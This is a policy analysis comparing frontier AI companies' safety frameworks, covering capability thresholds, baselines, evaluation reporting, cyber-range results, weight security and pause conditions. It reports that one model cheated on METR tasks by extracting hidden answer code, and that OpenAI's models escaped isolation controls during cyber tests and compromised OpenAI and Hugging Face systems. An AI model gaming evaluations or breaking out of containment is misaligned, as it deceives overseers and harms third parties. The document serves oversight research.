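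The model is further from Anthropic's novel threshold in both versions of the expert case. A team would have to be able to use it in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise need to recruit, and there are only a small number of these specialists, perhaps hundreds. Making a capable virologist faster does not meet that threshold. Anthropic introduced this wording in May 2026. The earlier text focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes. If the virologist led such a team, the old wording might have covered the model. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could alter the outcome of a case like this one.

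Google DeepMind's level is the hardest to apply from outside in either case. The graduates and the virologist probably both count as people with low to medium resources, and the wording does not separate known threats from new ones. The company then has to estimate expected harm, which combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be. Two assessors could accept the same laboratory results and still disagree about how many graduates would want to attack anyone. Estimating expected harm ties the threshold more closely to the danger that matters, but it requires a judgement that the test results can't settle.

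### Fixed and moving baselines

A company can compare its model with the tools available at a fixed date, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a static historical standard, or with those available when it runs the test, which gives the model's marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline is close to having only search engines and textbooks. Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI should give similar results, as long as other tools haven't improved much since 2021.

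The main objection to a moving baseline is "risk creep". Each new model may add too little danger to cross the threshold, while the total keeps growing. The invented company's test shows how this could happen. Four of twenty graduates succeed with the tools of 2021, and a model is over the threshold if it doubles the number who succeed. Three companies then release models one after another, each freely available before the next company runs its test.

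| Model | Graduates who succeed, out of 20 | Compared with the previous best | Compared with 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.75 times | 1.75 times |
| B | 12 | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| C | 18 | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |

With a moving baseline, no model crosses the threshold, although nearly all the graduates can now do the work. With a fixed baseline, B and C both cross it. Once more than ten of the twenty graduates succeed without the new model, the threshold with a moving baseline is impossible to cross, because no model can double that number. A careless company can make matters worse for everybody by releasing a dangerous model without protections, because the next company's model then seems to add less.

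As already mentioned, fixed baselines can hold back a careful company while its rivals offer the same help with weaker safeguards. The Forum adds that developers may be unable to keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules. A fixed baseline can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. If better laboratory kits let eight graduates succeed without any AI, a model that raises the number to twelve has tripled the 2021 figure but increased the current one by only 50%.

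Most of the companies combine the two baselines, using different ones at different stages. OpenAI measures ability against a 2021 baseline, but its framework allows it to adjust the required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's definition of High, read alone, doesn't show that competitors can affect which safeguards it requires. In 2025 Anthropic also combined a fixed 2023 baseline for ability with a clause about competitors' safeguards.

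Anthropic's current policy has a detailed procedure for marginal arguments. If the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that affected the decision. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors, must both approve the risk report. The company also commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. This partly addresses risk creep, since readers could see the total rising even while each model's share stayed small, but it would not stop the rise.

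The Forum suggests that companies could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would make it harder for any one company to fall below the common standard, but that standard could still drop if several companies lowered theirs together. A fixed baseline for the capability threshold is probably better for comparison, with any allowance for competitors written separately into the deployment threshold. Readers could then tell whether a company thinks its model is safe or only thinks others are no safer.

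### Thresholds in words and in scores

Most of these thresholds are qualitative: the company describes the ability in words and then judges whether the evidence meets that description. Microsoft chose this approach to stay flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. The drawback is that the thresholds are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the biological High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. In a country with a million such novices, that could be a hundred people or all million. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that each developer has to use its own judgement about what "significant" means, and it suggests that the industry agree on a meaning.

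The vagueness has already caused trouble. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. OpenAI had the same difficulty with ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. It wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it was treating the launch as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

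Both companies responded to the doubt by adding safeguards, which is the cautious way to read a vague threshold. A company under more commercial pressure could decide that the same wording didn't require them, without breaking any promise. Anthropic also notes that its uncertainty left it with only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

A numerical threshold helps others compare frameworks only if they know what the number measures. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In version 3.0 of its framework, this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. Capabilities compound, so if "effective scale", a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grows ninefold in a normal year, doubling the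 pace means it grows 81-fold. By July 2026 the company had to rule out another reading, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress does not change. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, seems to avoid these arguments. METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on benchmarks to assess their models. If a company commits to adding safeguards when a model scores above 60 per cent on a named test, an outsider with the model and the test can check the result. Two companies that name the same test can compare their limits directly. But Magic also describes dangers in words. Its biological threshold refers to "expert-level guidance", and the company promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

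Benchmarks saturate, meaning that models eventually score so well that the results no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily. Scores can also be a poor measure of a model's ability to cause real harm. A model may answer every written question about growing a pathogen and still be unable to help a beginner whose culture keeps dying. Anthropic found that when its models pass such tests, the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high.

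A fixed test can also tie a company to a poor measure. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its preset tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had already run into this problem when it replaced the placeholder tasks that its first policy specified for testing autonomy, because one reading of that policy would have required amending it first.

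Test scores are more useful for ruling danger out than for establishing it. A low score on an easy test is fairly good evidence that a model is below the threshold, provided the testers tried hard to get a high one, but a high score mostly shows that the company needs a harder test. A company could publish the score that will trigger further investigation, and define the threshold itself in words that specify who does the task, what the task is, the success rate and the baseline. Checking a threshold such as "At least half of biology graduates complete the work, compared with a fifth using the tools of 2021" still requires a laboratory trial, but another company could run the same trial and say whether its own model meets the description.

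## Describing tests so that results can be compared

Another company can repeat a test only if the first company describes it in enough detail. Readers need to know both the kind of test and its conditions, because the same model can fail a task with a small computing budget and complete it with a larger one.

### Names for kinds of test

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum offered common names for tests in two briefs, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* and a companion that covers only biology. The table uses their terms but separately lists agent tasks, which the biology brief counts as benchmarks.

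| Kind of test | What the testers do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | They give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers, usually automatically. | How the model compares with others on the same set |
| Agent task | They give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. | Whether it can do a whole job without human help |
| Red-teaming | They play the part of an attacker and adapt to what the model does. | Which dangerous abilities or gaps in the safeguards an attacker could find |
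| Uplift study | They give one group of people the model and another group only other resources, such as web search. | How much the model helps people |
| Safeguard test | They make harmful requests of a model with its protections switched on. | How much dangerous help still gets through |

Some of these names describe a method and others a purpose, so they overlap. To find the most a model can do, testers examine it before the company adds safeguards, and they may fine-tune it (train it further for the task). Safeguard testers work afterwards, mostly by writing prompts, and test again when the company changes the model or gives it a new tool.

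Red-teaming can test a model's harmful capabilities or its safeguards. The Forum's general brief describes it as a way to draw out harmful capabilities and to measure the risk that remains, while the biology brief puts more weight on testing existing safeguards. A company that writes only that it "red-teamed the model for biology" hasn't told readers whether the safeguards were on. Benchmark scores can be just as ambiguous. Testers can ask a model the same dangerous questions and count either correct answers or refusals, so a score of ninety per cent could be alarming or reassuring depending on which they counted.

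"Biology evaluation" is also a loose term. The Forum divides such tests into four domains: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes, where the model does the work itself. It splits hazardous knowledge into six steps, from having the idea for an attack to amplifying its effects. One company's biology benchmark might test textbook facts while another's tests troubleshooting a single dangerous step, so a model's score on one would poorly predict its score on the other.

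The word "baseline" can mean two things. In an uplift study, it is what people achieve without the model, but in benchmark results, a "human baseline" is usually the score of people who took the same test as the model.

### Eight details that results depend on

Two companies' test results are hard to compare unless both report the eight details below. Nearly all of these details are also criteria in STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

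- Model version: companies often test a snapshot and then keep training, so the released model may be more capable than the tested one.
- Safeguards on or off: a model that refuses dangerous questions scores low, but someone who gets around the refusals has its full ability.
- Tools: web search, or a "scaffold" (software that lets a model plan and act in steps), can make a model far more capable.
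- Elicitation effort: without knowing how testers prompted or fine-tuned the model, and for how long, readers can't tell a weak model from a weak attempt.
- Computing budget: a model with more time, or more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), can try more approaches and correct more mistakes.
- Number of trials: results vary from run to run, and the best of many runs means something different from the average.
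- Human baseline: "expert" could mean a graduate student or a specialist with twenty years in the field, and the people may have taken an easier or harder version of the test.
- Scoring rule: the same answers can earn very different scores, depending on what counts as success.

Testing a model without its safeguards may understate the danger, because training a model to stop refusing can damage its other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

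The scoring rule can matter more than any difference between models. METR (2026) estimated a "time horizon" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, but more than 270 hours if it counts as success, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the runs with cheating doesn't solve the problem, because that leaves no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks.

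The answer format can also affect how results compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. When each question had one correct option to pick, both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better than o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI also converted another benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended answers. OpenAI explained the change clearly, but readers can't directly compare the open-ended score with a multiple-choice score under the same name.

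Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That makes the results look more serious than they did as a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

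### Worked example: a 32-step network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs an agent task called The Last Ones. It is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can safely let a model attack. The model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

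Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested successive models on this range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines their results with later ones and proposes using the range as a trigger for safeguards. The last row of the table comes from a joint British and American test in July. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Release | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions | 95% interval for the completion rate |
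|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
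| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.45 |

Anterola and colleagues give the interval for 2 of 10, and the same method, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, produces the others. The result is compatible with a true completion rate for GPT-5.5 anywhere between 0.03 and 0.56. If the rate were below 0.03, the model would have less than one chance in forty of succeeding two or more times in ten. If it were above 0.56, the model would be just as unlikely to succeed two or fewer times.

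Ten runs are therefore too few to establish much. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs in about one of every eighteen such tests, so a score of 0 of 10 doesn't establish that a model is incapable. Scores of 2 of 10 and 6 of 10 are not clearly different either, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in six by chance. Twenty completions in a hundred runs would narrow the interval to between 0.13 and 0.29, but the test would cost ten times as much.

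The average number of steps is useful because it also measures partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both scored 0 of 10, but Opus got about five steps further on average.

The Mythos row shows why the model version matters. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for the newer one. The average of 22 steps probably belongs to the older checkpoint. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps, and six full completions would account for 192 of them, leaving the other four runs with an average of only seven steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 managed. With three completions, the other seven runs would average about 18 steps, which is much more plausible.

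GPT-5.5 also has two published results. The Decoder reported AISI's early figure of 2 completions in 10 runs, while AISI's later article gives 3 in 10. A difference of one completion could easily be due to chance, but it would matter to a company whose threshold was "at least three completions".

### The effect of the token budget

Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount. GPT-4o's 1.7 steps therefore aren't directly comparable with the other rows, although a larger budget would hardly have closed the gap. A result of 0 of 10 means the model did not finish within the token limit, and an attacker with more money might get further. AISI adds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a low limit underestimates new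 models more than old ones.

AISI still deliberately limits models to a low budget of 2.5 million tokens per task on a separate suite of shorter cyber tasks. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit lets AISI follow progress over time, but the results understate what the models can do. A company deciding whether a model is dangerous needs results at a high token budget, while a reader comparing models needs results at the same budget for all of them. Publishing results at several budgets would serve both.

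Fixed test conditions have already made some comparisons possible. AISI ran open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens. One of them, GLM-5.2, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. If AISI had changed the limit between tests, it could not have separated the models' progress from the effect of the new limit.

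### From mid-2026 to December

Four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two most reliable succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

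The range is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders, models are not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes one with stronger security and no planted route. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results on the easier range in the summer, never solved it.

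The phrase "every completed run" covers two counts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if testers leave out the interrupted run and 92% if they count it as a failure. Leaving it out seems fair, since the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers need both numbers to judge. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the change since April is very large. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

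### Standards for reporting tests

STREAM is the most detailed attempt to specify what companies should report. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and scored it, elicitation, results, baselines and interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, not to uplift studies or red-teaming.

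Each criterion has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a fuller standard, worth a whole point. For elicitation, a company meets the minimum by listing its methods, such as how it prompted the model and which tools it provided. For full credit, it must also give details such as token limits and any fine-tuning data. Other criteria cover which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, whether the company chose them before the test, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The company must put everything in the model report so that readers don't need to search the original benchmark papers.

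STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of testing. A company could earn full marks for honestly describing a poor test, but readers could then at least see that the test was poor.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-described test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. In the o3 report, coverage ranged from 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA to 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions.

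The companies could fill some of these gaps by copying one another. On the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. None of the three printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Full elicitation was also the rarest commitment in METR's comparison of frameworks, so readers often have neither a company's promise to do it nor the detail needed to check whether it was done.

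All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring an existing standard. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. But their sample leaves out companies that published too little to assess, so the industry was probably doing worse than these three.

### Details that companies withhold

Some omissions have good reasons. A sample question about a pathogen or an account of how testers got around the safeguards could teach an attacker something. Companies may also regard their elicitation methods as trade secrets, or worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a March 2025 brief on reporting tiers for AI-bio safety evaluations, which came out five months before STREAM.

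Under STREAM, a company can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The company can also black out parts of a sample question. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, it removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the question's structure and notes that the question is about average in difficulty. Readers can then judge what kind of task the model faced without learning how to do it.

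Review by an assessor works better for checking one company than for comparing two. An assessor can confirm that a company elicited its model's capabilities properly, but readers still won't know whether a competitor gave its model twice the budget. To compare the results, someone would have to see the details of both tests or run the tests themselves.

### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes can avoid much of this problem by testing different companies' models themselves under the same conditions. The British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its 2024 release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after its release.

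The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones and the usual limit of 100 million tokens, so its single completion can be compared directly with the results in the table above. They also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

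The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, but Kimi K3's safeguards were apparently still in place. This probably made little difference, since those safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements also meant the institutes could run only some of the tests. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on more tasks, so they gave it a wider confidence interval.

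Joint testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, but only the developer can provide a closed model with its safeguards off. The institutes keep some of their benchmarks private. This stops developers from training on the questions, but outsiders can't repeat those tests and have to rely on the institutes' description of them.

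## Naming safeguards, security levels and conditions for stopping

When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to act. Most of the measures companies promise in their frameworks fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model that the company runs, and security measures protect the weights from theft or alteration. If these measures aren't good enough, the company has to stop some part of its work, and the frameworks differ a good deal on which part.

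### Safeguards and their purposes

In 2024 Anthropic planned its deployment safeguards in four layers. Access controls match the protections to the people using the model. Classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers, block harmful exchanges as they happen. Slower monitoring examines conversations more thoroughly afterwards. The last layer detects new ways around the protections so that staff can block them quickly.

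The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts similar measures under "deployment mitigations". For risks from AI research and misalignment, the term also covers "high-risk internal deployments", such as employees using a model to automate AI research. Readers who take "deployment" to mean public release would miss these internal uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

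Two companies could run the same monitoring system and list it under different headings, so it is safer to compare safeguards by purpose than by name. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a taxonomy for one domain, biological misuse, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025).

### Security levels for model weights

RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals making a moderate effort, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations.

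Google and Anthropic both refer to these levels in recommendations to the whole industry. The table matches their thresholds as closely as the wording allows.

| Ability | Google recommends | Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with modest resources or basic training to make known weapons | "Security Level 2+" | precautions against opportunistic theft, with no RAND level |
| Replacing a world-leading specialist in designing a new weapon | no separate threshold | roughly RAND level 4 |
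| Greatly accelerating AI progress | level 3 | roughly RAND level 4 |
| Fully automating the work of AI researchers | level 4 | roughly RAND level 4 |

The companies agree on the last row, but neither promises to reach level 4 on its own. Google writes that the whole field must adopt that level, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because that level matches what other companies apply to similar models.

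Google invented "Security Level 2+", which starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's level 3 is for much the same attackers, so Google's label may mean more protection than its number suggests. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures, which RAND called "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Two companies could therefore both cite level 3 and have different controls. An auditor can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to the weights much more easily than whether it would stop a criminal syndicate.

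Anthropic's standard for models that help with known weapons has a different gap. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard has to stop. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that widespread unguarded access was more likely to come from people bypassing the safeguards than from theft. Google added protection against insiders at about the same level of danger. A reader worried about disloyal employees could not learn of this difference from either company's label.

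### What remains of AI Safety Levels

ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In the first policy, in 2023, an ASL could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and introduced "Capability Thresholds" for what models can do. Under the revised policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds needed the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security.

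Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has used ASLs only for protections it already has. It found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should address.

Anthropic keeps ASL-3 as a minimum. It promises to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections for models that help with known weapons, and to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses for models that help with novel weapons. The ASL number therefore no longer rises with the danger. A model that helps a biology graduate and one that replaces a world-leading weapons specialist could both have "at least ASL-3" protections, although Anthropic recommends that the industry apply a higher standard to the second.

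### How much protection is enough

The phrases that companies use for adequate protection can be interpreted in many ways, as the invented company's case shows. In its laboratory test, 20% of graduates succeeded with only the internet and 60% with the unprotected model. Suppose the safeguards turn away nine out of ten people who ask for dangerous help, and those people do no better than the internet-only group. Of 1,000 graduates who try, the 900 turned away produce 180 successes and the other 100 produce 60, for a total of 240. The internet alone would have produced 200 successes and the unprotected model 600, so the safeguards remove 90% of the 400 added successes and leave 40.

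Whether 40 is few enough depends on the standard. For each standard, the table lists the evidence that would show a company had failed to meet it.

| Standard | Company | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI | More risk remains than the company should accept, but the phrase sets no maximum. |
| reduce the risk to "an acceptable level" | Google | The same, except that a small release or rivals' weaker safeguards can make up for imperfect protection. |
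| "appropriate safeguards" | Amazon | Malicious users can reliably draw out the dangerous ability. |
| a "strong argument" that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic, for the industry | A reviewer shows that they would, or that the argument has a serious hole. |
| classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones | Anthropic, for itself | The same attackers get past the new classifiers more easily than the old ones. |

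OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify the level of assurance, and so commit the company to little. The objection seems right about the phrase itself, since OpenAI could use it to defend either releasing the invented model with 40 added successes or holding it back.

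Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new security level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's promise about its classifiers is the easiest of the five to test, because it compares one product with another. Outsiders would still need access to the original classifiers, which only Anthropic can give them. The promise guarantees only that protection won't get worse, so if the first classifiers were too weak for a more capable model, equally robust ones would be too.

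### Stopping a release and stopping development

A company can keep a dangerous model from the public and still be at risk from it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal cybersecurity tests the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not told them to target Hugging Face. A rule that applies only to public release would not have prevented this.

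The main frameworks treat the two kinds of stopping quite differently. For Meta, the table uses METR's December 2025 record. The Future of Life Institute has since described Meta's pledge as weakened.

| Framework | What stops a release | What stops development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model could cause catastrophic harm, and safeguards don't keep the risk below acceptable levels. | the same condition |
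| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model is "highly capable", the company can't meet the required standard, and one of two competitive situations applies. | the same condition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model is High or Critical, and safeguards don't sufficiently minimise the risk. | The model is Critical, and the company has not yet specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. |
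| Google, April 2026 | The model has crossed a threshold, and the remaining risk is not acceptable. | The model has crossed a threshold, and the security of its weights is not adequate. |
| Meta, December 2025 | at least the condition for stopping development | The model is Critical, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. |

Google allows a model to remain in development, and employees to use it, as long as its weights are secure, even if its misuse safeguards fail every test. Google considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders.

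Anthropic has changed the most. It now defines a "highly capable" model as one over its threshold for automated AI research, and it promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

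Neither promise applies if one of two competitors is careful and the other is careless. They also don't apply to a model that can help make biological weapons but can't automate AI research. Anthropic would still have to maintain its ASL-3 protections for that model. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it made a stronger promise in 2025.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI came close to this condition in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity but had not established that it was. It tightened its security controls, paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training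 and evaluation. Work that met the new controls could continue. A company that promises to "pause" could mean one experiment, one model or all its training, and it should specify which.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Companies give two main reasons for making their requirements depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Google argues that some measures have little value to society unless the whole field adopts them. For example, securing one company's model weights does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another company.

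The companies' clauses allow different things. Suppose a rival releases a model without safeguards that gives graduates the same help as the hypothetical company's model. Then 600 of the 1,000 graduates can succeed whatever the hypothetical company does.

Under Google's rules, the company could count the rival's model as evidence that its own release adds little risk, and it would need only to match the rival's weight security. OpenAI's clause, discussed earlier under baselines, would require the company, among other things, to remain more protective than the rival, but safeguards that turned away one person in ten would satisfy this. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company would have to follow the procedure for marginal arguments, also discussed there. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards when it can do so at similar or lower cost,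 though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

One objection is that every company can use the same excuse, so one careless release can lower protections across the industry. This is a version of the risk creep described earlier. Companies also have to judge rivals' safeguards without being able to inspect them, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor scenarios apply.

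The objection gives a reason to make these clauses temporary. If the rival fixes or withdraws its model, weak safeguards that added no risk before will start to add it, and a company should then have to restore its original requirements. Anthropic disputes that a unilateral pause would reduce the total risk, and the objection doesn't show that it would.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers already use safety cases in other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies produce them and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Google now requires a safety case when a model reaches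 a critical capability level, to supplement its assessment of the remaining risk.

The invented company's safety case might begin with the claim that releasing the model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause an epidemic. Three narrower claims would support it:

- The safeguards turn away at least nine in ten people who seek dangerous help, according to tests by outside specialists.
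- Staff close newly discovered gaps within a day, according to records of past responses.
- Criminal groups are unlikely to steal the weights, according to a security audit.

If three in ten of the outside specialists get past the safeguards, the first claim is false. The expected number of successes rises from 240 to 320, so the model adds 120 successes instead of 40. The company then has to strengthen the safeguards or explain why its main claim still holds. Readers could not have told from the phrase "appropriate safeguards" which test result should worry them.

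Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about the risks from misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, because it had become difficult to confidently rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

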